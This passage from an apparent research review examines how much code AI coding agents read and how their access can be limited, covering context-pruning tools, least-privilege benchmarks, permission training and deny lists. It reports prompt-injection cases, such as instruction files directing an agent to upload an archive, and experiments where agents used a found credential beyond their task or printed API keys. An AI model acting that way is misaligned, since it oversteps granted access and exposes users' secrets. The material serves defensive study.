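| SWEzze's selection | 289 | 261 | 210 |

Sam-Bodden's rerun gives a rough idea of which of these gaps are larger than chance would produce. If 9% of outcomes flip between identical runs, about 43 issues in 500 change. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the totals of two identical runs would typically differ by about √43, or six to seven issues. The flip rate might be different for other models and easier issues, but this estimate is a better guide than assuming no noise.

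By that standard, giving the models all the retrieved code was barely distinguishable from giving them none, since they solved only four to eight more issues with it. When SWEzze cut the text to about a sixth, two of the models solved 22 or 23 more issues than with the full text, which is very unlikely to be noise. Qwen3-Coder-Next's gain of 10 is less certain. A little well-chosen supporting code therefore seems to help more than a lot of loosely related code, which mostly adds cost.

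Compression also broke some repairs. Jia and colleagues examined 30 failures on issues that GPT-5.2 could solve with the full text. In 17 of them the compressor had damaged the structure of the code, in 8 it had failed to distinguish similar pieces, and in 5 it had kept something misleading. In one case, the task was to set a length limit on a username field, but two rival compressors kept little except one function that checks whether a field is hidden. The model made its patch depend on that unrelated check, and the tests failed.

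### Tools for an agent that is still searching

SWEzze works on code that another program has already found, but an agent in the middle of a task has to find the code itself, and it spends most of its tokens doing so. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when mini-SWE-agent ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading and searching files took 76.1% of its tokens, running programs 12.1% and editing 11.8%.

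SWE-Pruner filters the output of file reads. The agent adds a question to its command, such as "How is authentication handled?" A small model with 0.6 billion parameters scores every token in the output for relevance to the question, averages the scores for each line and gives the agent only the lines above a threshold. Because the question changes from step to step, the filter can keep error handling on one read of a file and date formats on the next.

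Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026) observe in *CODESTRUCT* that agents usually request whole files or ranges of line numbers, and that a range can cut a function in half. Their tool, CodeStruct, parses the file so that an agent can request a function or class by name and get all of it and nothing else. If the agent names only a file, CodeStruct returns the full text of a small file or the signatures from a large one. In one repair of the web framework Django, an agent using ordinary text tools read about 300 lines and took 21 steps to find the right function, while an agent using CodeStruct read about 50 lines and took two steps.

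Fetching single functions makes sense because Qin and Xie found that most of a file is usually irrelevant, even when the file is needed. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) examined 2,500 agent runs and concluded that the choice of function helped distinguish successes from failures, while the choice of file was too coarse to do so.

The table shows how the two tools affected repairs on SWE-bench Verified. The last column gives total tokens for SWE-Pruner and input tokens for CodeStruct.

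| Tool | Model | Issues solved without it | Issues solved with it | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Pruner | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 353 | 360 | −23.1% |
| SWE-Pruner | GLM 4.6 | 277 | 283 | −38.3% |
| CodeStruct | GPT-5 | 330 | 336 | −19.1% |
| CodeStruct | GPT-5-mini | 302 | 310 | −31.9% |
| CodeStruct | GPT-5-nano | 98 | 202 | +40.8% |
| CodeStruct | Qwen3-Coder | 306 | 331 | −12.5% |
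| CodeStruct | Qwen3-32B | 74 | 80 | −17.5% |
| CodeStruct | Qwen3-8B | 66 | 65 | −38.3% |

Most of the changes in solved issues are about the size of the noise, so the safest reading is that the tools saved tokens without reducing the number of issues solved. GPT-5-nano is the big exception, but it used more tokens, so its gain did not come from reading less. CodeStruct also changes how agents edit, and the number of GPT-5-nano runs that produced no patch fell from 233 to 36.

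Token savings are a poor measure of how many different lines the agents saw, because each request repeats the earlier ones. With SWE-Pruner, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished in an average of 41.7 rounds instead of 51.0. If every round used the same number of tokens, the shorter sessions alone would save 18% of the tokens. If token use per round grew steadily through the session, they would save about 33%. The measured saving of 23% is between the two. The filter removed lines, but these totals don't show how many.

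A filter can lead an agent to open more files. In tests where agents answered questions about three projects, GLM 4.6 took more rounds with SWE-Pruner than without it, and Wang and colleagues found that it tended to explore more files before answering. It still used 29% to 54% fewer tokens, but it may have been exposed to more text written by strangers.

Jia and colleagues got worse results from SWE-Pruner than its developers did. In their Agentless test, GPT-5.2 solved four more issues with SWE-Pruner than with the full text, but DeepSeek-V3.2 solved six fewer and Qwen3-Coder-Next eight fewer. These differences are within the noise, and Jia and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own tool. The setting also matters, because Agentless gives the model the code only once, while an agent in a loop can notice that something is missing and read the file again.

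### Scouting by metadata

*FastCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) delays loading code until the model has chosen what to read. The model first examines a list of candidate files, classes and functions, with details such as each one's signature, documentation comment, number of lines and how it turned up. Searches at this stage return file names and match counts without the matching text. The tool also adds code connected to the candidates, such as the functions they call. The model then keeps some candidates, drops others and either searches again or stops. FastCode sets a budget of lines according to how hard the question and the repository look, and loads the chosen code at the end.

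Its developers tested it on four benchmarks:

| Task | FastCode | Comparison | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a repository | Score of 43.28 | Cursor 43.17, Claude Code 42.08 | About 55% below Cursor |
| Questions with up to a million tokens of code | 80.0% correct at the largest size | 69.8% for the same model reading everything | Over 90% lower at 256,000 tokens |
| Naming the file to repair | 86.1% right at the first guess | 77.7% for the best earlier method | 18 to 22 times cheaper than agents such as OpenHands |
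| Completing practical tasks with a repository | 46.3% | 40.7% for OpenHands with the same model | At least 15 times cheaper than OpenHands |

The margin over Cursor is tiny, and the commercial tools ran with their default models, so that comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the model. The savings are more convincing because they are so large. But only the last task requires the agent to get something working, and answering a question about code leaves more room for error than changing it.

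Metadata reveals less than code, but comments and file names can still contain personal data or injected instructions. Sam-Bodden's test shows that signatures cannot replace the source. Signatures are useful for choosing what to read, and both FastCode and CodeStruct use them this way.

### The case for reading more

An agent that starts editing after the first few plausible files can't take account of code it never opened. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 issues. Earlier studies had found that longer runs fail more often, but hard issues cause both long runs and failures. When different agents were compared on the same issue, longer runs succeeded more often. Agents that gathered context before editing and put more effort into checking their work also succeeded more often. Better agents may happen to have both habits,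 so this does not prove that making a given agent read more would improve it.

The issues that all 19 agents failed to fix included twelve that each needed a change of ten lines or fewer in a single file. The best agent had found the right file in all twelve cases. One of these bugs, in the plotting library Matplotlib, affected Macs with high-resolution screens. Each time a figure was saved and loaded again, its resolution doubled, from 200 to 400 to 800 and so on. The fix takes three lines, but writing it requires knowing that another part of the library doubles the resolution for the screen and stores the original value elsewhere.

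Jia and colleagues use the same bug as an example. A model repaired it with SWEzze's selection because the selection included a line from another part of the library that shows how the screen scale is calculated. Two other compressors removed that code, and the repairs failed. One case can't settle much, but this one fits both sides of the argument, since the repair needed code from outside the file being edited but very little of it.

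In *KISS Sorcar*, Sen (2026) gives a coding agent standing instructions to read more widely. The agent must read every file before editing it, because models otherwise rely on a partial reading or on an old version from their training data. Before making a change that spans three or more files, it must list every file it will change and why. Sen writes that without this list, the model is often halfway through the change before it finds that other files need changing too. In the date example, the list might have included the report generator that swaps the day and month back. The rules come from Sen's experience building the tool, and there is no measurement of how much each one helps.

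An agent can still fail after it has reached the right code. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), which divides agents' runs into searching, reading and editing, is largely about such failures. More reading would not obviously prevent them.

### Finding several pieces at once

Missing code is a bigger problem when a decision depends on several separate facts. *The Missing Complement* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) measures this with SERBench, a benchmark of 500 moments from the middle of coding agents' runs. Each moment has an expert-reviewed list of what the agent still needed to know before its next decision. One requirement might be the code that handles errors, and any of several functions might satisfy it. A search method picks from a prepared pool that averages about 81 pieces of code and always contains a complete answer. It succeeds only if its picks satisfy every requirement.

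With five picks, the best existing method found complete evidence for 78.7% of the moments with one requirement and 36.2% of those with three or more. Some drop is inevitable because the method must find evidence for every requirement. If it did so for each requirement independently with a probability of 0.787, it would cover all of three about 49% of the time (0.787³). The measured rate is lower still, partly because the same five picks sometimes have to cover more than three requirements.

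Ordinary search methods also score each piece separately, so they may return three versions of the error handling and nothing about logging. Feng and colleagues had language models choose the pieces as a set, which raised the two rates to 86.1% and 50.3%. In these tests, the pool of pieces always contained the answer. When the methods had to search the whole repository, the new method found complete evidence in 38.8% of cases and the best existing one in 33.8%.

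To test whether a gap in the evidence matters, Feng and colleagues gave two models complete evidence for 52 repair decisions and asked them where to make the change. They then replaced the code for one requirement with other code. The precision of the models' choices fell by 12 percentage points for one and 11 for the other. In a smaller trial with full repairs, 11 of 23 repairs passed the tests for the bug itself when the evidence was complete, compared with 8 when one requirement was missing, but there were too few cases to be sure of the difference.

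A low limit on how much code an agent reads is therefore riskiest when the task has several parts. A limit of five functions might be enough to fix a spelling mistake in an error message, but it might cause a wrong repair when the parser, the report generator and the import routine all depend on the same date order.

The new method also reduces how much the agent reads while increasing the total amount of reading. It gave the agent about 3,700 tokens of code, 40% less than the best existing method needed for the same completeness. To choose that code, it used about 41,500 tokens in three calls to other models, which looked through short extracts from many more pieces of code. If a company hosts those models, it also receives the extracts.

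### Do AGENTS.md files narrow the search?

A project's developers already know where things are, and many tell the agent in instruction files such as AGENTS.md. Attackers can also easily put text in these files. If an overview of the project led agents straight to the right folder, it would be an easy way to reduce surplus reading.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that it doesn't. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 issues from popular projects, with and without an instruction file that the agent had generated. They also used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied such a file. Eight of those 12 files contained an overview of the code, as did nearly all the files generated by three of the four models.

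The instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before first touching a file that needed changing. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps to reach such a file, because it searched for the instruction files and read them, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put them in its context. Agents with an instruction file also searched more, read more files and ran more tests.

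Generated files raised the average cost by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, and had no significant effect on success. The developers' files raised the cost by up to 19% and the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, but the increase in success could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21).

The agents did act on the files, using a particular installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that following the instructions led to the extra exploration and testing. They recommend including only requirements that agents could not find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions. All the projects were mainly in Python, which models handle well, so an overview might help more with an obscure language.

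### What remains within reach

None of these tools restricts an agent's access to the rest of the repository. An agent with SWE-Pruner can leave out the question and receive the whole file. An agent with CodeStruct can ask for any function in any file that it could open before. If the date-parsing agent reads 300 lines instead of 1,500, its read set shrinks by 80%, but it can still open all 2,000 files.

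These tools help prevent accidental disclosure, but they are nearly useless once an attacker controls the agent. They select code by its relevance to the agent's current goal, even if that goal is malicious. SWE-Pruner, for example, keeps the lines that answer the agent's question. If hostile text leads the agent to ask where the project stores its production password, a good filter will return that line.

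The tools can reduce how much code leaves the developer's machine if they run locally. SWE-Pruner and SWEzze both use small models that a developer could probably run that way, so the lines they remove would never reach the agent's provider. Other ways of saving money can send code to more companies. Sen describes a pattern in which a cheap model explores the repository and then passes the whole conversation to a stronger model for the edit. If the models belong to different companies, both companies receive the code that the first model read.

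### Search indexes

An agent can avoid reading most of a repository if another program has already processed it. Before FastCode can produce its list of candidates, it has to index the whole repository. It splits the code into files, classes, functions and documentation, and records their keywords and the connections between them. It also computes an embedding for each piece, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so that a search for "invoice date" can find a function that uses neither word.

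Where the embedding model runs greatly affects the transmitted set. Suppose the 2,000 files in the running example average 150 lines of 40 bytes. The repository then contains 12 MB of text, and the 300 lines the agent needs come to 12 KB. If the model runs on the developer's machine, building the index transmits nothing. If it runs on a company's server, the indexer sends all 12 MB before the agent has read a line, a thousand times as much as the task needs. This upload, like Grok Build's, would not appear in a log of the agent's reads.

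The index also holds parts of the code wherever it is stored. A keyword index contains words from the code, and a search service may keep the passages themselves so that it can return them. An index on the developer's disk adds a copy to a machine that already has the code, while one on a vendor's server relies on the vendor's retention rules and security to protect it. If a developer deletes a password from the code, it may remain in the index until the index is rebuilt.

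CodeStruct needs no index because it parses one file at a time, typically in under a fifth of a second. This means it can't follow connections between files. Kim and colleagues point out that doing so would require an index of the whole repository, updated after every edit.

A team can also search without sending code to anyone if it runs the language model, the embedding model and the index on its own machines. With the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30b, FastCode's first result was the right file in 75.6% of cases, compared with 86.1% with Google's Gemini-3-Flash. The open-weight model is substantially less accurate, but its score is close to the 77.7% of the best earlier method.

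## AuthBench: can a model say in advance which files a task needs?

SWE-Pruner, CodeStruct and FastCode reduce what an agent reads but still let it open any file in the repository. Limiting its access means deciding, before the agent starts, which files it may open, when there is no finished patch to consult. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current language models make that decision. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic tasks for an agent working in a terminal.

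### What the model has to write

For each task, the model receives the instruction and the terminal environment. It then writes a policy that lists which files the agent may read, write and execute. Here is an invented policy for the date-parsing bug:

| File | Read | Write | Execute | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date parser | Yes | Yes | No | Contains the bug |
| Report generator | Yes | Yes | No | Relies on the faulty date order |
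| Import routine | Yes | No | No | Feeds the parser |
| Test script | Yes | No | Yes | Checks the repair |
| Test settings | Yes | No | No | The test script opens them |
| Production passwords | No | No | No | Nothing in the task uses them |

The policy has to cover more than the needed set. The model can repair the parser without reading the test settings, but the test script opens them when it runs, so the agent couldn't check its work without access to them. Programs often depend on other programs and files, and whoever writes the policy has to foresee all of these dependencies.

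Human reviewers checked the permission labels for each task, and AuthBench includes programs that test whether the task succeeds and whether an attack succeeds. Both tests are necessary because a policy that allowed nothing would block every task along with every attack, while a policy that allowed everything would do well only on task success.

A task may also have more than one smallest policy, so a model's policy can differ from the reviewed one without being wrong. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, notes that Yan and colleagues allow for several smallest policies because different agents can reach the same result by different routes. Xu shows that there can be several even for a fixed list of operations. To read a project's description in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, a program can use a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which change data,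 or a read-only permission that covers 565 operations across more services. Neither permission contains the other, so which is smaller depends on whether the owner worries more about damage or disclosure. Xu also generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% to 33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, an interface to the company's cloud services, had no single smallest permission, compared with about 3% for Google.

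### Too little access and too much

Frontier models often left out permissions that the task needed and granted access that was sensitive or that the task never used. In the running example, a model might leave out the test settings, which the agent needs to test its repair, and let the agent read the production passwords, which it could then leak.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models are not simply too cautious or too permissive. Suppose a model gives each file a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the task is to need it, and the harness allows access to every file that scores at least *t*. The policy is correct only if

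lowest score of a needed file ≥ *t* > highest score of any other file

If the test settings score 0.3 and the production passwords score 0.6, no value of the threshold *t* works. Setting it to 0.3 allows both files, and setting it to 0.7 allows neither. Anything between 0.3 and 0.6 allows the passwords and withholds the settings, when it should do the opposite. Changing the threshold can't fix this because the passwords would still rank above the settings.

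Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, varied such a threshold on office tasks instead of coding tasks. Two models, RoBERTa-large and Claude Haiku 4.5, predicted which of 15 permissions each task needed, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small model, on 500 labelled tasks and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only six examples. The table shows their results on 100 further tasks. Excess risk is the average weight of the unneeded permissions granted per task, with each permission weighted from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk).

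| Threshold | RoBERTa: tasks with all needed permissions | RoBERTa: excess risk | Haiku: tasks with all needed permissions | Haiku: excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 73% | 0.42 | 78% | 0.67 |
| Middle | 79% | 0.63 | 89% | 1.12 |
| Loose | 84% | 0.97 | 90% | 2.88 |

Every move along the scale reduces one error and increases the other. Moving Haiku from the middle setting to the loose one more than doubled the excess risk, but only one more task in 100 got every permission it needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use, which required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and that precision be at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any setting.

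The two errors were also distributed differently across permissions. At the setting Noyan recommends, three of the 15 permissions accounted for 58% of RoBERTa's unneeded grants, so a few special rules could prevent many of them. The omissions were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so there is no obvious one to fix first. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on who may request what, also supports separate remedies. Its results favour enforcing denials outside the model when a program can check them, and training models better to reduce their failures on authorized requests.

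More reasoning did not solve the problem in AuthBench. When models reasoned for longer, each became more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Some settled on broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others on tight policies that broke the task. Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote probably wouldn't solve the problem either, because a vote can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

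### Listing first, then removing

Yan and colleagues blame the practice of asking for the whole policy in one answer, because the model then has to find all the necessary access and reject all the unnecessary access at the same time. They propose two steps instead. The model first works through the task without carrying it out and lists everything the agent might need. It then checks whether the task gives a reason for each entry and whether the entry is sensitive.

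For the date bug, the first step might list the parser, the test script, the test settings and a .env file, included because projects often load one at startup. The second step would drop the .env file if nothing in the test run loads it.

With this method, success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that had tended to grant too little access, though the typical gain is probably smaller. Attacks succeeded less often for every model tested. Encouragingly, the method reduced successful attacks without the loss of task success that a stricter threshold would normally cause.

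Another of Xu's experiments suggests that the first step is the hard one. Six frontier models chose from Xu's lists of smaller and larger cloud permissions, and in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions they picked one that was sufficient and had no smaller sufficient alternative. A model in AuthBench gets no such list and has to work out for itself which permissions the task needs.

The second step can only remove entries, so a file that the model fails to foresee stays out. If the model overlooks the report generator when planning the repair, the agent won't have access to the generator when it discovers the problem. CapScope has the same difficulty because it also predicts scope in advance. The agent therefore needs a way to request more access during the task. These requests need not give it more total access than a good plan would have. In 23,448 workflows built from Google's permission tables, Xu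 found that choosing a smallest permission at each step led to a smallest permission set for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. Those workflows had known steps, though, unlike the search for a bug.

### Training a model to use less access

A developer can also train the agent to use less access as it works, without first writing a policy for it. Tu and Tu (2026) did this in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with four billion parameters. The agent worked in a terminal and with tools connected through MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside services.

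A program outside the model scored every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading sensitive data, acting broadly, and leaving lasting changes. It scored the command before it ran and the observed effects afterwards, and kept the higher score. Each task also had a reviewed limit for each kind of authority. For each kind, the excess was

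excess = max(highest score during the task − limit for the task, 0)

Suppose the task is to read a bug report and suggest a patch, so the limit for changing data is 0. An agent that applies the patch itself might score 0.5 for changing data, and its excess would also be 0.5. If the task had asked for the edit, the limit would have been higher and the same action would have produced no excess.

Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a program rewards the better ones. Most of the reward came from completing the task, and excess authority reduced the total, so the model could not do well by refusing to act.

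Tu and Tu trained the model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. It attempted 276 ordinary tasks four times each and 224 tasks with more safety risks eight times each, 2,896 attempts in all. The untrained model received the same instructions, including an instruction to use the least privilege necessary.

| Result of the attempt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success without excess authority | 64.36% | 98.48% |
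| Success with excess authority | 4.56% | 0.79% |
| Failure | 31.08% | 0.73% |

Successful attempts with excess authority fell from 4.56% of all attempts to 0.79%, or from 132 to 23. Because the untrained model failed far more often, the improvement is slightly larger when measured as a share of successes, from 6.6% to 0.8%. But most of the 34-point gain in safe success came from attempts that would previously have failed. Some of those failures may also have involved too much access, because the checks reject unwanted changes. The training clearly taught the model to do the tasks as well as to limit access.

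The result also comes from the best of three training runs. On a sample of 206 test tasks, the three trained models reached 86%, 98% and 86% safe success, compared with 62% for the untrained model. Tu and Tu chose the best one before running the full test, but the 206 tasks were part of that test, so the final score is slightly inflated. All the tasks were synthetic. Two hundred of the 500 belonged to families that the model had not seen in training. It succeeded safely in all 1,020 attempts at them, but they used the same tools and the same kind of checking program as the training tasks.

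The restraint did not carry over well to a different test. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, which measures how often an agent uses a powerful tool when a less powerful one would do, including after the weaker tool fails temporarily. With the benchmark's normal prompt, the untrained model used the more powerful tool in 45.2% of cases and the trained model in 45.0%. A prompt that asked for low privilege lowered these rates to 41.2% and 37.9%. After further training on 400 tasks, half of them in the style of ToolPrivBench, the rate under the normal prompt fell to 38.05%. The model seems to learn mainly the kinds of restraint it is trained on.

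The six scores are also a poor measure of ordinary surplus reading. An agent that opened the currency module while fixing the date bug would probably have no excess, since the module is not sensitive and reading it changes nothing. The trained agent can still open everything it could before training. Tu and Tu sensibly recommend using the training alongside sandboxes and permission checkers.

### Removing a permission and running the task again

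AuthBench and the training both depend on someone's judgment of what each task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses experiments to test what a task needs. Its tool is meant to detect malicious instructions in files such as AGENTS.md.

In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename the function calculateTotal to calculate_total without changing what it does. Under the project's instruction file, the agent must first upload an archive to another computer. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the other computer.

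Aletheia first runs the task with all three permissions. It then restores the project to its original state and runs the task again without the permission to connect. The agent still sees the instruction to upload the archive, but the sandbox blocks the connection. Tests check the renamed function after each run. Aletheia considers a permission *p* unnecessary for the task if three conditions hold:

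1. The result passes the tests when the agent has every permission.
2. The result passes the same tests when the agent lacks *p*.
3. Removing *p* really reduces what the agent can access.

The third condition matters because permissions overlap. If the agent may read the whole folder, removing its separate permission to read the archive has no effect, so a second pass would prove nothing. Aletheia tests each permission against the full set, so *n* permissions take *n* + 1 runs, or four in this example.

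With GPT-5.5 as the agent, Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. It took an average of 44 seconds and cost about $0.22 per harmless file. That 3.5% false-alarm rate may still be a nuisance. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, a team would have to review about 35 harmless files for every real attack.

The test was also fairly easy because every file came with the same renaming task, which has little need for credentials or uploads. If the task had to download a package from a site where an attacker could also receive stolen data, removing access to the site would break the task, and Aletheia would not flag that permission.

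### What a passing test proves

If an agent passes a task's tests without a permission, it doesn't need that permission for the task as the tests define it. Another task may still require it. For example, publishing a release requires connecting to another computer, even though renaming a function doesn't. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the three false alarms as a reason to test instruction files on the tasks they were written for.

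The tests may also miss part of the task. In the date example, an agent without access to the report generator could pass the parser's tests and still leave the monthly reports wrong. A team that used this result to decide which files to share would withhold the report generator, even though the agent needed it.

Failure is weaker evidence, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the missing permission. It might choose a bad plan or use up the eight turns allowed in this experiment. Outcomes can also vary by chance, as about 9% did in Sam-Bodden's identical reruns. Repeating the restricted run would help distinguish chance failures from those caused by the missing permission.

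Testing permissions one at a time also doesn't show which ones can be removed together. If an agent has two editing tools, it can rename the function with either one, so each seems unnecessary. If both are removed, it may be unable to make the change. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem when they looked for the code a repair needs, by leaving out each piece they had successfully removed before trying the next. Their method finds a set that works as a whole, but the order of the removals can affect which set it finds.

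Removal can't choose permissions for a new bug in advance, because by the time a restricted run passes the tests, the agent has already fixed the bug. Testing each of the 2,000 files in the running example separately would also take 2,001 runs. The method is more practical for a repeated job, such as a weekly update of a project's dependencies, where one week's results could set the next week's permissions. Even then, an unusual update might need a file that earlier ones did not.

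### The same gap in user prompts

People who write to chatbots face a similar choice about what to disclose. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured how much personal information a prompt needs for the answer to remain useful. It used 533 prompts, including ordinary requests to chatbots and multiple-choice questions in medicine and law.

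The method can delete each sensitive detail, such as a name or a place, replace it with something vaguer, or keep it. "New York" might become "a city in the U.S." A prompt with five details has 3⁵, or 243, possible versions. The search starts with the most private version that might work and gradually restores information until the answer is good enough. For ordinary requests, another model judges whether the new answer is as good as the original. For the multiple-choice questions, the model must choose the right answer all five times it is tested.

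On ordinary requests, the search could delete 85.7% of the sensitive details for GPT-5 and make another 8.6% vaguer, so only 5.7% had to stay unchanged. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it could delete only 19.3%. How much information is needed therefore depends on the model as well as the task, as it does with code. The larger model isn't necessarily better for privacy, though, because a small one can run on the user's own device.

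Zhou and colleagues then asked the models to choose what to hide without searching. Their choices mostly revealed more than the search result for GPT-5 did. The models preferred vaguer wording even where deletion would have worked and the instructions said that deletion protected privacy better. Some choices hid more than the search had and still produced a useful answer, so the search does not always find the true minimum, and the real gap may be larger than the measured one.

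Models mostly erred by disclosing too much in prompts, but in AuthBench they also left out access that the task needed. A coding task may depend on a long chain of files and programs, so a model has more chances to omit one. Zhou and colleagues excluded prompts that were mostly code, so their deletion rates don't measure how much of a repository an agent could do without.

The search judges a shortened version of an ordinary request by comparing its answer with the answer to the original. A remote model therefore has to receive the full prompt first, which limits the search's use for protection. Zhou and colleagues suggest that providers supply a predictor tailored to each model, and point to work that uses small models on the user's device to clean prompts before sending them. That would keep the deleted details private, but the predictions would have to be much better.

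## Limits stated in words: rules files, ignore files and permission checkers

Developers can limit an agent's access themselves instead of letting a model choose it. Suppose the team with the date-parsing bug wants its agent to stay out of a payroll folder. The team could write "do not read the payroll folder" in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, also called a rules file. It could list the folder in an ignore file or deny list, which the harness checks before its own tools open anything. It could also use a permission checker, a second model that approves or blocks the actions the agent proposes.

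An instruction in a rules file works only if the model follows it. A deny list doesn't depend on the model's compliance, but it covers only the tools that the harness checks. A permission checker can assess actions that nobody thought to list, but it has to infer what the user would have wanted.

### A rules file and a found token

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a rules file keeps agents within limits. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, all with approval prompts switched off. They worked on small projects under three conditions: no rules file, a 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules.

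In one part of the experiment, every agent except Gemini CLI faced a situation like the one at PocketOS. Their token for the job did not work, and a more powerful one was in a file the task didn't require. For this part, Dhuri added a rule against using any credential the agent had not been given for the task. Each of the three agents worked on five projects under each condition, for 15 runs per condition.

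The found token reached the test service in 5 of 15 runs with no file, in none with the rules file and in 4 with the neutral file. All nine were OpenCode runs. With the rules file, OpenCode tried once to use a found token in a destructive request, but a filter in front of the service blocked it.

The neutral file had little effect, so the rule itself probably influenced OpenCode, but the evidence is weak. If the blocked attempt counts as a use, OpenCode used the token without the rule but not with it on four of the five projects. If the rule had no effect, four differences would all point the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. Token use was also only one of many outcomes Dhuri examined. Claude Code and Codex never used the token under any condition, so their results don't show whether the rule works.

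The rule concerned using the token, which happens after reading it. In two runs without a rules file, Claude Code reported that it had found the token but not used it. The token had probably still entered the model's context and gone to the provider. Dhuri's setup also accidentally repeated the NordLayer problem by leaving API keys for four companies in every agent's environment. In one run, OpenCode listed its environment and printed all four keys.

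Dhuri had planned to run the first two conditions both with and without the filter, but a script error left it on for three of the four kinds of boundary. In the 90 runs with the filter, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three without the rules file and two with it, and the filter stopped all five attempts. Five attempts are too few to show whether the rules file made a difference.

### Did the rules file change how much agents read?

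The average number of files read per step was 3.9 with no instruction file, 4.3 with the rules file and 4.6 with the neutral file. This apparent evidence that instruction files increase reading comes from one agent, Gemini CLI, the only one whose file reads Dhuri's software counted. The software recorded zero for every Claude Code step, which pulled the averages down, and had no data for Codex or OpenCode. Gemini CLI's own averages were 10.0, 11.3 and 12.9.

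The increase was largest with the neutral file, so the rules can't be the main explanation. The increase fits the finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that agents with an instruction file read more files. The main rules file contained no instruction to read less, so the experiment does not show whether such an instruction would work.

Another result suggests that the effect of a rule such as "read only what you need" would depend on the agent. With the rules file, Codex passed 67.7% of Dhuri's hidden tests, down from 99.0%, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. One rule required certain requests to carry a key that prevents them from taking effect twice. Another told the agent to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex applied the first rule to parts of the program where the task had not mentioned a key, and some hidden tests failed. Better wording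 could fix that rule, but "read only what you need" is even more open to interpretation, so one agent might skip the report generator while another reads the whole repository.

### What the exclusion lists cover

A deny list doesn't depend on how the model interprets it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, while CLAUDE.md only shapes what the model tries to do. Deny lists differ in what they cover, and none necessarily covers everything the harness does, as Grok Build's upload showed.

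| Product | Setting | Agent's file tools | Shell commands | Search index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Read deny rules | Covered | Some covered; the sandbox extends this | No index mentioned |
| Codex | Denied reads in a sandbox profile | Covered | Covered while the sandbox is on | No index mentioned |
| Cursor | .cursorignore | Covered | Not covered | Covered, as of May 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | Content exclusion | Covered in the app and command-line tool | Not specified | Not specified |

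In Claude Code, a Read deny rule applies to the built-in file tools and to common shell commands that name the file, but not to every program that could open it. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for blocking those other programs. The built-in file tools run outside the sandbox, so a team needs to check that both the deny rule and the sandbox cover a sensitive folder. Another setting blocks the file tools from accessing anything outside the working folders.

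A .claudeignore file has no effect in Claude Code, although a developer coming from another tool might expect it to work. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of mistake, which goes unnoticed.

Codex can block the agent from reading particular paths or patterns while still letting it edit the rest of the project. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the same boundaries apply to the programs Codex starts, including git and test runners. Full-access mode removes these boundaries.

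Cursor blocks its agent from files listed in .cursorignore and ignores .env files by default. Cursor's *Ignore files* warns that terminal commands and connected tools may still be able to read these files. A staff member in the forum thread *cursorignore ignored for command prompt functions* called this a known limitation and advised users with sensitive data to approve every terminal command themselves.

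The May 2026 version of Cursor's page also said that ignored files were blocked from indexing. Cursor respects .gitignore too, but a user complained in the forum thread *Security Issue* that the documentation did not make clear whether this limited the agent or only the index. The current help page describes these files as excluded from "AI context". It is safer to list secret files in .cursorignore as well.

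GitHub Copilot's content exclusion lets administrators on Business and Enterprise plans choose files that Copilot should not use as context. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced in September that the app and command-line tool now apply it, but did not specify whether this covers files read by shell commands. As of August, GitHub did not support content exclusion in the agent mode of Visual Studio Code and other editors. GitHub also warned that an editor might indirectly pass on some information from an excluded file. The same exclusion list can therefore have different effects in the command-line tool and in an editor.

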